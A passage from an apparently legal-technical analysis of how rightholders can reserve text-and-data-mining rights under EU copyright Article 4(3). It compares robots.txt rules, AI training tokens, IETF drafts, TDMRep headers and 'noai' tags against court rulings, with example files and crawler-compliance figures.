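| Terms page that no link leads to | Yes | No, if crawlers cannot find it | No |
| Prose ban on all bots that doesn't mention mining | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Robots.txt rule that excludes all bots | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The English page closely resembles BoligPortal's policy, which named data mining and was linked on the site but still failed on appeal. The page is therefore a harder case for supporters of prose than it looks, and the "Probably" in the table depends on a court asking what available software can do, not what scrapers typically do.

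The notice on the Finnish page should get the same result as an equivalent English notice. Otherwise, protection under an EU-wide directive would depend on the rightholder's language. The format reading avoids this problem because a coded signal means the same on a site in any language.

Suppose a photographer writes "No text and data mining" across a picture. Software could extract words from images long before language models existed, so supporters of the capture reading might accept the notice, although the words are not stored as text. She has a better chance under the comprehension reading, since current models can read words in pictures. Her notice also stays on every copy of the image, unlike a terms page. But the crawler has to download the picture before it can check for the notice. The developer would need the exception for temporary copies to cover that download, and LG Hamburg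 interpreted the exception strictly.

The terms page without a link shows why the capture reading is not enough on its own. Software could capture the text if given the address, but no crawler would come across it. A court that accepted the capture reading would probably still reject the notice because the rightholder had not reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". A missing link does not by itself invalidate a reservation, however. Websites rarely link to their robots.txt files, but crawlers find them because they are always at the same address.

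A website that bans all bots in its terms, without mentioning mining, leaves more to interpretation. The Hamburg courts accepted a similar ban as an express reservation, but the appeal court counted the missing reference to mining against its machine-readability. A current language model could probably infer that a ban on all automated downloading covers downloads for mining. It would have more difficulty with a site like BoligPortal's, whose policy prohibited crawling but whose robots.txt file allowed every bot, because it would have to decide which statement the owner meant. The first Danish court gave effect to the policy, but a crawler that checks only robots.txt would still crawl the site.

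The owner can express the same ban as a robots.txt rule that excludes every bot. That rule is machine-readable on all three readings, because any crawler that follows the protocol can obey it without interpreting a sentence. But the rule doesn't mention mining, so it may not reserve the right to mine "expressly". The Hungarian judges seem to have thought it does, since they regarded robots.txt as a way for a publisher to object to mining.

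## Signals for a whole site: robots.txt and its extensions

A site-level signal is a reservation that covers a whole website or a set of its addresses. The most common one is a rule in robots.txt, a format Martijn Koster devised in 1994 and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as the standard RFC 9309 in 2022. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022) sets out how a crawler has to read the file and what it does when two rules conflict. A court can therefore establish how a crawler should have interpreted a rule, which is often impossible with a prose notice. But the rules are about fetching files, not the mining of works that Article 4(3) covers.

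### How a crawler reads the file

A crawler goes through three steps for each address it wants to fetch.

1. It finds the file. Robots.txt is always at the top level of the server that holds the address. For example.org/photos/bridge.jpg, the file is example.org/robots.txt. If the same picture is at images.example.org, the crawler has to read a different file, images.example.org/robots.txt.
2. It picks a group. The file consists of groups, each of which begins with one or more "User-agent" lines that name crawlers. The crawler looks for its own name and ignores capitalisation. Only if it finds no group with its name does it use the group marked with an asterisk. If there is no such group either, no rules apply.
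3. It compares the path of the address with the "Allow" and "Disallow" rules in that group. The rule with the longest matching path decides. If two matching rules are equally long, "Allow" wins, and if no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the file.

A site without a robots.txt file places no limits on crawlers. If the file exists but the server returns an error, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits, at least for a reasonably long period such as 30 days.

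Suppose a newspaper publishes this file at example.org/robots.txt:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

GPTBot is the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data, and CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, whose archive LAION used.

| Crawler | Path | Group | Longest match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | /photos/bridge.jpg | First | Disallow: / | Must not fetch |
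| GPTBot | /press/logo.png | First | Allow: /press/ | May fetch |
| CCBot | /photos/bridge.jpg | First | Disallow: / | Must not fetch |
| A new AI crawler | /photos/bridge.jpg | Asterisk | Allow: / | May fetch |

No group names the new crawler, so it follows the last group and may fetch the entire site. Deleting that group would not help the newspaper, because then no rules would apply to the new crawler. The editors may have listed the two bots because they object to all AI training, but no software can determine that from the file.

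### What a ban on fetching reserves

The newspaper's file can be an express reservation even though it does not mention mining, copyright or a reservation. Mining requires copying, so a ban on automated fetching also rules out automated mining of the site's content. The Hamburg courts accepted similar reasoning for the photo agency's notice, which banned bots without mentioning mining.

However, operators exclude crawlers for many reasons unrelated to copyright. The only reason Koster gives is that it may be inconvenient if crawlers visit every address. A shop that keeps all bots out of its search results and shopping carts is probably worried about server load.

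Much of this doubt disappears if the rule names a training crawler. A rule against GPTBot is hard to understand as anything but an objection to training. A rule against every bot covers more miners, but its purpose is less clear. Under the standard, a crawler should describe its purpose when it identifies itself to a server.

A ban on fetching also covers fewer people than a reservation, which applies to everyone. An employee who saves five hundred articles by hand for a commercial analysis is preparing to mine them, but she is not a crawler. A developer who buys the same articles from a scraping company never sends a request to the newspaper's server. Neither has broken the protocol's rules, but both would need a licence if the file is a valid reservation against all mining.

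The file is also controlled by whoever runs the server, who may not hold the rights. Keller and Thomson (2026) point out in the IETF draft *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* that a preference in robots.txt implies only that a server is its source. This is no problem for a newspaper that runs its own site and owns its articles, but a photographer who shows her pictures on a portfolio platform cannot edit the platform's file. The platform could add a rule for each user who objects, but crawlers need not read more than 500 kibibytes of the file. At 28 bytes for a line such as "Disallow: /users/annemeier/", that covers about 18,000 users. The platform could avoid the limit by moving everyone who objects into one folder, but the photographer would still depend on the platform to do it.

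### Names that change and crawlers with two jobs

Blocking by name works only if the operator knows the names. According to Google's *Changelog*, on 23 November 2026 Google added twelve crawlers and other fetching programs to its documentation and explained that they were not new. In July it had renamed the fetching program for its NotebookLM product, although it still supports the old name for now. Google did not present any of these as training crawlers, but an operator who relies on lists of names would have to follow such changes at every company. The protocol also does not stop a crawler from using a false name.

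The operator can instead exclude all bots under the asterisk and allow a few by name. This excludes new AI crawlers from the first day, but it also excludes useful crawlers the operator has never heard of, such as those of a new search engine or a web archive.

Blocking a crawler works poorly when it collects pages for both search and AI training. A publisher that blocks Googlebot to avoid training also loses its Google search traffic. Google therefore introduced Google-Extended, a name that no crawler uses when it visits a site. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), a site can use this token to refuse the use of its pages for training Gemini models and for grounding in Gemini Apps and Google's Vertex AI service. Grounding means basing an AI answer on pages retrieved at the time. Googlebot still fetches the pages for search. Google told the World Intellectual Property Organization,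 a UN agency, that publishers can apply the token to a whole site, to directories or to single pages. Apple offers a similar token called Applebot-Extended.

Under a training token, "Disallow" means "do not use this for the named purpose" rather than "do not fetch this". That is much closer to what Article 4(3) requires, and Szpunar mentions Google-Extended as an example of a reservation. But each company defines its own token. Google's token covers both training and grounding, which may not be mining, and leaves out AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google Search. These features depend on the rules for Googlebot and a separate setting in Google's Search Console, according to *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026). A refusal addressed to Google-Extended also has no clear meaning for any other developer.

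### Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. An operator adds a line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" to robots.txt. The three terms are "search", "ai-train" and "ai-input", the last of which covers live use of a page in an AI answer. If the operator leaves a term out, the signal neither grants nor refuses permission for that use.

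Cloudflare also supplies explanatory text that operators put in the file as comments. It describes any restriction in the signals as an express reservation of rights under Article 4 of the directive. Crawlers skip comments, so this text would achieve little alone. It is more useful next to the signal. Software can act on "ai-train=no", which deals with the form, and the comment answers the objection about "expressly" by making clear to a court what the operator meant.

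Proponents tried to bring these terms into an official standard. *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals*, an individual proposal that the IETF hosts but does not endorse, contained three categories for a working group to take up. A version from October 2025, *AIPREF Content Signals*, expired on 4 April 2026.

Really Simple Licensing 1.0, which a group of publishers and technology companies released in December 2025, adds licence terms through a line in robots.txt that begins with "License:". The line points to a second file, which lists the uses that the publisher permits or prohibits and the payment it wants, for example a fee each time a crawler fetches a page.

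The Disruptive Competition Project's objection to coded legal terms applies to such files, but it is weaker than it seems. A developer knows whether it has bought a licence, so its crawler can treat any condition the developer has not met as a refusal. "Training permitted for a fee" then has the same effect as "no training" for anyone who has not paid. Conditions that a developer can meet only after crawling are harder to handle, because a crawler can't determine, for example, whether a model trained next year will credit its sources.

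### The IETF's two drafts

The IETF formed a working group on AI preferences (AIPREF) nearly two years ago. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, traces the group's formation partly to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to follow machine-readable preferences. The group has adopted two drafts, one that defines uses of content and another that connects preferences to web content.

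The September 2026 version of the vocabulary, which Keller (who also wrote the Open Future analysis) edits with Thomson, has three categories.

- "AI training" means using a work to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model.
- "AI use" means feeding a work into a generative model when the user did not supply the work directly. Retrieval for chatbot answers is the obvious example.
- "Search" means using works in an application whose main purpose is to select them and direct users to them. It requires a link to the original and allows excerpts, but not AI-written summaries.

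An operator can allow or disallow each use. If the operator does neither, the preference is "unknown", and the draft does not prescribe a default. In Europe, Article 4 provides one by permitting mining unless the rightholder has objected.

The definitions resolve two of the doubts about the phrase "no AI training". Adapting an existing chatbot with a few thousand documents counts as training because it modifies the chatbot's parameters. Training a spam filter falls outside the category because the filter classifies messages and does not generate content.

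However, the categories cover much less than mining. When LAION compared pictures with captions, it did not modify any model's parameters and used a model only to score how well they matched. If the photo agency had refused "AI training" and "AI use" in 2021, its refusal probably would not have covered the comparison that the Hamburg courts examined, unless a court regarded preparing a training dataset as part of training. In October 2025, the Content Signals proposal still described the working group's draft as envisaging a broad category called "Automated Processing". The September 2026 version has no such category, so rightholders can't use the draft's terms to reserve all mining.

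In Europe, calling a refusal a "preference" should not stop it from counting as a reservation of rights. A developer could argue that a preference is only a wish, because Keller and Thomson write that recipients can choose whether to follow preferences and that their draft does not affect the law. But the vocabulary is also meant for countries where preferences create legal obligations, and a published refusal in agreed terms is hard to mistake for a wish.

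The second draft specifies where preferences go. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose a header for individual files and a new rule, "Content-Usage", for robots.txt. A site could write:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Crawlers may fetch everything outside /drafts/, but the operator refuses training on all of it except the pages under /press/. The "Disallow" rule governs fetching and "Content-Usage" governs how the fetched content is used, so a site can stay in search results while refusing training.

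The proposal has three consequences that matter for copyright.

Pages that crawlers may not fetch under robots.txt carry no usage preference. If a developer obtains a page from a disallowed path such as /drafts/ through a third party, it finds no refusal of training for that page, although the operator seems to have wanted to protect it most. A court could still treat the "Disallow" rule as a reservation of rights.

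**Named crawlers.** A crawler that has its own group ignores the group with the asterisk. A site with separate groups for thirty crawlers would have to add the new line to each group, or its refusal would not apply to those crawlers.

**Later changes.** A new preference applies only once the crawler has fetched the updated robots.txt and then fetched the page again. This fits the legal rule that a reservation does not make earlier copies unlawful, but it does not mean that a developer may copy its stored files again for a new model. Crawlers may also use a stored robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so a site that publishes a reservation at noon may have to accept copying by some crawlers until noon the next day, or sue over copies that followed the standard.

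Both texts are working drafts, and the IETF warns against citing them as anything else. Work on the vocabulary has progressed since Keller called it largely stalled. According to Cooper, the definition of AI training is close to settled, although some wording is still open, and the group has provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. The category for live use by AI systems remains contentious. In October 2026, *AIPREF Content-Usage*, documentation from the website-checking software company Lumar, still rated adoption of the new rule as "specification only".

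### The shared opt-out of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a single robots.txt instruction against AI training. On the same day, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted the specification to the IETF as draft-kelley-aipref-training-preference-signal and told the working group that Anthropic had begun to implement it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the example from the draft:

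```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use where a crawler's name would normally go. Kelley calls this name a "policy token". The group opts the entire site out of AI training except the pages under /press-kit/, for which it signals a preference for training. As usual, the longest matching path takes precedence.

Unlike the "Content-Usage" rule, the token requires no change to the syntax of robots.txt. RFC 9309 allows letters, hyphens and underscores in names, so existing software can read the line and treat an unknown token as another bot's name. The two underscores at the start make a crawler unlikely to match the token to its own name. A site needs only one such group, however many crawlers it already lists.

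The announced dates differ. Microsoft will honour the preference as it crawls from 1 February 2027, and Google intends to support it in early 2027. OpenAI has indicated the coming months, and Kelley gave no date for Anthropic's support to go live. Meta has not committed to supporting it, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*.

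The new token does not replace older rules, and Kessler reports that a group of rules for all bots does not match it under the draft. A site whose file lacks the token has therefore expressed no preference about training under the draft, even if it has excluded every crawler for years. The draft defines only its own signal, however. Whether a general "Disallow" rule is a reservation under Article 4(3) is a question for the courts, so a developer who obtained pages from such a site by another route would take a risk in treating the missing token as permission.

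The draft uses the working group's definition of AI training, so the token covers only generative models, and its scope may still change with that definition. The companies may not all apply it in the same way. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the signal as concerning "foundational generative AI training", which could be narrower than the definition if, for instance, OpenAI does not count later adaptation of a finished model as foundational. OpenAI has promised further details when it implements the signal.

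Google's version is broader in one respect. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's plan to treat a refusal through the new token as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site explicitly mentions Google-Extended. Because Google-Extended also governs grounding in Gemini Apps, a publisher that wants to refuse only training may drop out of Gemini's answers too. The publisher can avoid this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but doing so also permits training. Apparently, it can't use robots.txt alone to refuse Google's training and stay eligible for grounding.

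The proposal has no equivalent token for search. Cooper finds this notable because the two companies that hold almost the entire web search market support the proposal and could have made it simple for a site to declare "search: yes; AI training: no". A site can partly do this by letting search crawlers in and refusing training through the token, but it can't limit search to the working group's definition, which covers links and excerpts but not AI-written summaries. The proposal also leaves out live retrieval, which is becoming more important to publishers as chatbots answer questions about the news.

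The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF receives more than a thousand a year. The working group has not yet considered it and may adopt it, merge it into the draft by Illyes and Thomson, or do neither. If nobody renews it, it expires on 3 May 2027. Cooper expects that its official status may not matter, since the largest companies read the token and that may be enough reason for site operators to add it to their files.

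Some publishers' representatives are sceptical. Abu-Fadel reports that Alex Springer, of the publishers' standards coalition SPUR, called the companies' early support "the antithesis" of the standards process and objected that the draft treats training as permitted unless a site opts out. At least in Europe, the second objection is to the law itself, since Article 4 already works that way. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites, objected that the companies have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl. If they check the token only when their own crawlers fetch a page, they can still get the same page from another supplier.

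### How many sites use these rules, and how many crawlers obey

Many news sites now block AI crawlers by name. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of sites that spread misinformation. Among the reputable sites, 60% excluded at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the others. The share among reputable sites rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, and they excluded an average of 15.5 AI crawlers by name. These figures can't be generalized to the whole web, because news publishers have a strong interest in licensing and staff who know what robots.txt is.

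Measuring compliance is harder because a researcher needs a site's server logs. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, used the logs of their own university. They changed its robots.txt in controlled steps over 40 days and observed 130 bots that identified themselves, along with many anonymous ones. Bots were less likely to comply as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. This is good evidence because the researchers set the rules themselves, but it comes from one institution, and bots may behave differently on a large commercial site.

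TollBit, which sells publishers tools to charge AI bots for access, found that about 13% of AI bot requests to sites in its network violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% in the fourth quarter of 2024. TollBit profits when publishers distrust robots.txt, and its count includes programs that fetch a page because a chatbot user asked for it. The operators of these programs often do not consider themselves bound by the file. The trend is still worrying, since most AI companies had publicly committed to respecting such rules.

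In autumn 2026, according to Abu-Fadel, the analytics firm ScalePost counted roughly a billion requests in 30 days from crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI across more than 50 publisher properties. Only 0.15% were for robots.txt. A low share is expected, because a crawler may reuse its copy of the file for a day and so needs to request it only once for every few thousand pages on a busy site. The 0.15% is about 1.5 million requests, or around 1,000 per property per day. That is more than enough for every crawler to check the rules daily, although the average does not rule out a crawler that never does. The figure does not show whether the crawlers followed the rules.

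Company statements cannot replace such measurements, but they matter in court. Google states that its common crawlers always obey robots.txt when they crawl automatically. A company that publishes such a statement would struggle to argue later that its software could not process a robots.txt rule.

A rightholder's reservation has the same legal effect whether or not miners obey it. Obedience can still matter indirectly under the Danish appeal court's test, which depends on what scrapers typically recognise. A crawler that fetches robots.txt and then disregards it has still recognised the rule, but a signal that no crawler looks for would fail the test, however clear it is.

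### When a site-level signal is a valid reservation

The result depends on the reading of "machine-readable" and on what the signal covers.

| Signal in robots.txt | Capture reading | Comprehension reading | Format reading | Main weakness apart from form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallow for all bots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not mention mining |
| Disallow for one training bot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not address other miners |
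| Disallow for Google-Extended | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Google | Does not address other miners |
| Content-Signal: ai-train=no | Yes | Probably | Only for crawlers that support it | Covers training, not all mining |
| Licence file that prohibits training | Yes | Probably | Only for crawlers that support it | The terms are in a second file |
| Content-Usage: train-ai=n | Yes | Probably | Not yet | Covers only generative AI |
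| Policy token against AI training | Yes | Probably | From 2027, for companies that support it | Covers only generative AI |

All of the signals are machine-readable under the capture reading, because robots.txt is plain text at a fixed address. The newer signals should also be machine-readable under the comprehension reading in 2026, because a language model can interpret "ai-train=no" and the meaning of the policy token is public. This does not apply to copies made several years ago, before the newer signals existed.

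Under the format reading, whether the policy token is machine-readable depends on the date. If a newspaper adds the token in December 2026, crawlers will not yet generally know the format, so the token is probably not machine-readable. From February 2027 the same line will be machine-readable at least for Microsoft. It is less clear whether support from four large companies will then make the token binding on everyone else. A small developer could object that it never agreed to the token. A court that uses an objective standard would probably ask whether a typical crawler operator could be expected to know the token, and the widely reported support of four large companies would be strong evidence that one could.

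The appeal courts in Hamburg and Copenhagen require that software can exclude the work automatically, so their approach leads to much the same results as the format reading. A "Disallow" rule for all bots meets that requirement most easily. The remaining doubt is whether such a rule counts as an express reservation, and the Hungarian court and Szpunar both point towards accepting robots.txt for this purpose. The doubt is smaller if the file also contains a sentence reserving text and data mining under Article 4(3). Crawlers will skip that sentence, but a court can read it to see what the rule was for.

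The newer signals state a purpose, but they reserve only part of what Article 4 permits. That is probably valid, for the same reasons as other partial reservations, and it will be enough for a publisher concerned only about chatbots. Such a reservation will not stop a company that mines the site for market research or, on the wording of the IETF's definitions, one that only filters pictures for someone else's training dataset.

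A publisher who wants to reserve all mining but still appear in search results can block all bots, allow the search crawlers it needs by name, and refuse training through both Google-Extended and the new policy token. This leaves a gap, because the file lets those search crawlers fetch everything and the tokens restrict only AI uses. To reserve other mining by the companies that run these crawlers, the publisher needs a signal with a broader term or has to rely on the sentence in the comments.

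## Signals for a single page: response headers and page tags

Robots.txt has no term for mining, and crawlers read it separately from the works it covers, whereas a page-level signal arrives with the content. The server can send the signal in the HTTP response headers, or the author can write it into the page as a tag, a piece of HTML that software reads and visitors don't see. The most developed signal of this kind is the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which covers only text and data mining.

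A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body behind many web standards, has worked on the protocol since 2021 in response to Article 4. *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)* (Le Meur, 2024) sets out the current version. The W3C hosts the group but has not adopted the protocol as a standard.

### How the TDM Reservation Protocol works

The protocol's "tdm-reservation" value is 1 if the rightholder reserves the mining rights and 0 if not. Crawlers must treat any other value, such as "yes" or "true", as if there were no signal, so a rightholder can lose the reservation through a small mistake. An optional link, "tdm-policy", leads to a document about licences.

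A site can publish these in three places. A file at a fixed address, example.org/.well-known/tdmrep.json, covers the whole site or parts of it:

```
[
  { "location": "/press/", "tdm-reservation": 0 },
  { "location": "/", "tdm-reservation": 1,
    "tdm-policy": "https://example.org/policies/mining.json" }
]
```

This newspaper reserves everything except its press material. The order of the rules matters. Under the specification, crawlers use the most specific match, defined as the first one in the list, whereas robots.txt goes by the longest matching path. *TDM reservation (TDMRep)*, specification.website's guide for site operators, gives an example that puts the rule for the whole site before an exception for press pictures, so a crawler that follows the specification would never reach the exception.

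The server can also send the values with a single response, here for a photograph:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-type: image/jpg
tdm-reservation: 1
tdm-policy: https://example.org/policies/mining.json
```

On an HTML page, the author can write them into the code as tags:

```
<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">
<meta name="tdm-policy" content="https://example.org/policies/mining.json">
```

If the values differ, the header overrides the site file and the tag overrides the header. If a response has neither, the site file's value applies. PDF and EPUB files can contain their own value, which overrides all the others. For example, STM (2025), the academic publishers' trade association, explains that a publisher can reserve its whole website with a header but set the value to 0 inside the PDF of an open-access article. Anyone may then mine the PDF but not the web page around it.

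W3C's *Notes, September 30th, 2025* (2025) describe a value of 1 as a "rights reserved" signal. It does not forbid mining outright, and the policy explains how miners can obtain permission, for example by asking for consent or paying a fee. If a 1 appears without a policy, crawlers should assume that no licence is available. A crawler can obey the 1 without opening the policy, so the Disruptive Competition Project's objection to legal terms in data files does not affect the reservation itself.

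### "noai" and other informal tags

Site operators use robots tags, which date from 1996, to give search engines instructions about single pages, such as "noindex". The X-Robots-Tag header does the same for any type of file. In November 2022 the art platform DeviantArt used this mechanism to introduce "noai", which refuses the use of a page's content in AI datasets, and "noimageai", which refuses the use of the page's images.

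These values are easier to adopt than TDMRep because much publishing software already supports robots tags. The widely used open-source tool img2dataset, which downloads images from lists of URLs, skips an image if its response header contains "noai", unless the user turns the check off. But "noai" has no agreed definition. It could cover only training image generators, or also training spam filters or retrieving pages live for chatbot answers, and it doesn't mention mining or copyright.

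DeviantArt soon applied "noai" to its users' pictures by default. This protects artists who would never have found the setting, but a miner could object that a default chosen by the platform is not a reservation by the rightholder.

Microsoft gave two older search tags, NoArchive and NoCache, a second meaning as an AI opt-out, and STM recommends such tags for Bing. According to Rijo, Microsoft will stop treating them as an opt-out on 1 March 2027. A publisher who has used NoArchive to keep a few articles out of Microsoft's training will then have to list the articles' paths under the new robots.txt token. In *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, Sasson (2026) advises sites to add the token now. NoArchive was probably never an express reservation against anyone else, because its name refers to stored copies and only Microsoft's announcement connected it with AI.

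Other projects would give headers better-defined terms. Illyes and Thomson's proposed Content-Usage header can accompany any type of file, but their draft has no page tag. Another proposal hosted by the IETF would put AI rules into X-Robots-Tag, but it does not define the vocabulary itself. Really Simple Licensing can use a header to point to its licence file. As Open Future explains, the Really Simple Licensing terms include "all", which covers automated processing in general and so comes close to the directive's concept of mining.

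### How the signals fare under Article 4(3)

TDMRep meets the requirement that rights be "expressly" reserved more clearly than a "Disallow" rule does. Its specification links the value 1 to the opt-out in Article 4 and takes its definition of mining from the directive, so a court does not have to infer a reservation from a ban on fetching. The value also covers all mining, including comparisons like LAION's. A refusal of "AI training" as the IETF defines it probably would not cover those comparisons.

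A publisher can also use a header or tag to reserve one article and leave the next open. Robots.txt can do this by listing paths, so the Disruptive Competition Project argues that TDMRep's controls by location add nothing. That is largely true of TDMRep's site file, but a header or tag is easier to manage article by article, since an editor could set it with a tick box while publishing. It also leaves a search crawler free to fetch the page.

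However, the reservation is so broad that it creates a problem for search. Search engines use AI to process pages, and the W3C group concedes in its notes that reserving all mining could oblige them to get the publisher's agreement before indexing. The group had wanted to avoid any effect on search, according to its requirements. Its members recommend admitting search crawlers through robots.txt, but the TDMRep specification doesn't include this advice. Le Meur (2026) suggests reserving all mining through TDMRep and then accepting particular uses through the IETF's signals. A judge could easily understand this as a general reservation with a licence for search. Crawlers would need an agreed rule for combining the two, which the specification doesn't contain.

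The Disruptive Competition Project also points to conflicts, such as a site that sends a 1 but lets GPTBot in through robots.txt. The two signals are compatible if the robots.txt rule concerns only fetching. For example, a newspaper that has sold OpenAI a licence might admit GPTBot and still reserve its rights against everyone else. But even without a licence, OpenAI could argue that a site agrees to training by admitting its training crawler by name. The reservation should prevail because it is the only signal that concerns mining, but publishers can avoid the argument by keeping their signals consistent.

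Many authors cannot set any of these signals. According to W3C's *Technique based on http headers*, headers are set in the web server's configuration or source code. The guide's example uses an old field name, "TDM-a", which crawlers built to the current specification will ignore. The site file is simpler, but W3C's *Technique based on a well known file hosted on the origin server* requires write access to a directory on the server. A tag requires control over the page's code. An illustrator who sells through a marketplace or posts on a social network usually has none of this access and depends on the platform. The platform could signal her objection more easily with headers than with robots.txt, because a header adds only a line or two to each response, while a robots.txt file covering every user who objects could exceed the format's size limit.

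Adoption is the protocol's most serious weakness. W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol* (2025), a presentation by the group, lists major book and academic publishers, newspapers and e-book distributors as users. Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), a reply to a Commission survey, reports only limited uptake, mainly among news publishers close to the protocol's development. According to specification.website, no major crawler operator has promised to honour TDMRep. The page names no author, but the technology industry's opposition to the protocol makes the claim plausible. One program known to have read the header was the company Spawning's software for model trainers. Open Future found in January 2026 that Spawning's tools for its own opt-out file and registry were no longer publicly available, so this software may be gone too.

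Under the Danish appeal court's test, a TDMRep signal would probably fail for now, because scrapers do not typically look for it. For copying done after the specification became public, it should pass the Hamburg appeal court's test, because checking for the value 1 in a known place takes a few lines of code. The Hamburg approach is fairer here, because it doesn't leave the choice of signals to the miners. But it needs a limit, because crawlers can't be expected to support every protocol that someone publishes.

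### The first copy

A crawler must download a page, and so copy it, before it can read the page's tag. If the tag is set to 1, the rights were already reserved when the crawler made that copy, so on a strict reading Article 4 did not permit it.

Headers cause less trouble than page tags because they arrive before the file itself, so software can stop the download when it sees a reservation value of 1. HTTP also has a request type, HEAD, that returns only the headers. The site file avoids the problem because the crawler reads it before fetching anything else.

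To justify copying a page to read its tags, the developer can invoke the older exception for temporary copies. LG Hamburg applied this exception to a crawler's check for a notice but not to LAION's downloads. LAION wanted the pictures for analysis, whereas a copy that exists only until the software has read a tag has no other use. An ordinary crawler falls in between, since it fetches every page to keep it if possible. Szpunar likewise thinks that whether a chatbot's technical copies need permission when it retrieves press articles depends on the circumstances.

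Consent is another possible basis. A publisher who puts a signal inside a page has to expect crawlers to download the page to read it, and can hardly object when they do. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a broader form of this reasoning in 2010, when it held that someone who publishes pictures openly without blocking search engines agrees to their being shown as preview images in search results. Consent to reading a tag would cover downloading the page and checking the tag, but not storing the page.

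A court could also interpret Article 4 so that a tag takes effect only once the crawler has been able to read it. The exception would then cover the first copy but no later ones. This would be practical, but under the directive's wording the exception depends on whether the rightholder has reserved the use, not on what the miner knows.

Whichever basis applies, the developer must discard the page and any extracted text, converted versions and backups as soon as its software finds the value 1. It can keep the address, the date and the value, because these are facts about the page and not parts of the work, and it will need them as evidence. A crawler that holds the page in memory, reads the tag and discards the page before storing anything is probably safe. One that saves everything to disk and filters it a month later has made lasting copies of reserved pages, and neither exception covers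 those copies well.

STM recommends tags partly because miners may collect pages first and filter them later. By then the header may be gone, but the tag is still in the stored page and can keep it out of the dataset, although the stored copy may already infringe. Discarding the header does not excuse the developer, because the reservation arrived with the response.

### A picture fetched from its own address

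Builders of image datasets often work through a list of image URLs and never open the pages that display the images. If a photographer shows a picture at example.org/gallery.html and stores the file at example.org/photos/bridge.jpg, such a builder requests only the second URL.

| Where she puts the value 1 | Does the builder's software receive it? | Does it cover the picture under TDMRep? |
|---|---|---|
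| Tag in the gallery page | No | No |
| Header sent with the gallery page | No | No |
| Header sent with the picture | Yes | Yes |
| Site file on example.org | Only if it checks the file | Yes |
| Site file on example.org, but the picture is on another company's server | No | No |

The tag would not cover the picture even if the builder had read the page. According to W3C's *Technique based on html meta tags*, a tag applies only to the HTML, not to images, audio or video the page refers to. This limit makes sense because anyone can display a picture from someone else's server. If tags covered such pictures, a blogger could release the photographer's picture of the bridge for mining by showing it on a page whose tag has the value 0.

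Her tag therefore reserves the text of the gallery page, but she can't claim that it also reserved the picture. A "noimageai" tag is a harder case because it refers to the pictures on the page, but a program that requests only the picture cannot find it.

Under Article 4, the miner loses the exception if a valid reservation exists, and under the Hamburg appeal ruling it has to prove that there was none. Article 4 imposes no separate duty to search for reservations, so how far the miner must look depends on where a valid reservation can be. A workable limit would include the responses that the miner's own software receives and the files at fixed addresses on the servers it contacts. Checking these takes little work, while finding every page that displays a picture would take far more, because there may be hundreds.

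That limit should not excuse a developer who has already accessed the page. Software that lists the addresses of pictures on a page could easily record a "noimageai" tag next to each address. A company that extracts the addresses and then downloads the pictures should not be able to ignore the tag merely because it uses a separate program for each step. A company that downloads from someone else's list has a better defence, and whoever made the list may never have copied the picture. The photographer could then have no claim against either. She can avoid this by sending the header with the picture itself.

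Kneschke's agency could not have used these signals in 2021, because the first version of TDMRep and DeviantArt's tags both date from 2022. But anyone who downloads the images on LAION's list today has to request the preview from the agency's server, which can now send the TDMRep header with a value of 1 to reserve rights. The agency cannot attach this header to copies that its customers publish on their own sites.

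## Signals for part of a page or for the work itself

Copyright protects a work wherever a copy of it appears, while robots.txt rules, response headers and page tags apply to web addresses. A photographer can send a reservation with every copy of a picture downloaded from her own server, but someone who downloads the picture from a fan's blog does not receive the reservation. A single address can also deliver works by several people, who may disagree about AI training.

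### One news page, four sets of rights

Suppose a newspaper reports on a storm at example.org/news/storm. The page combines material from four sources.

- The newspaper's staff wrote the article, and the newspaper holds the exclusive rights in it.
- An agency licensed the photograph, which the newspaper stores at images.example.org/storm.jpg.
- A living poet wrote the stanza at the end. The newspaper quotes it without a licence, under copyright's exception for quotations.
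- Readers wrote the comments, which the browser loads from another company's server at comments.example.net. Each reader owns the copyright in her comment, if it is original enough to have any.

The table shows which material each signal covers when the operator sets it to refuse mining.

| Signal | Article | Photograph | Stanza | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt on example.org | Yes | No | Yes | No |
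| TDMRep tag in the page | Yes | No | Yes | No |
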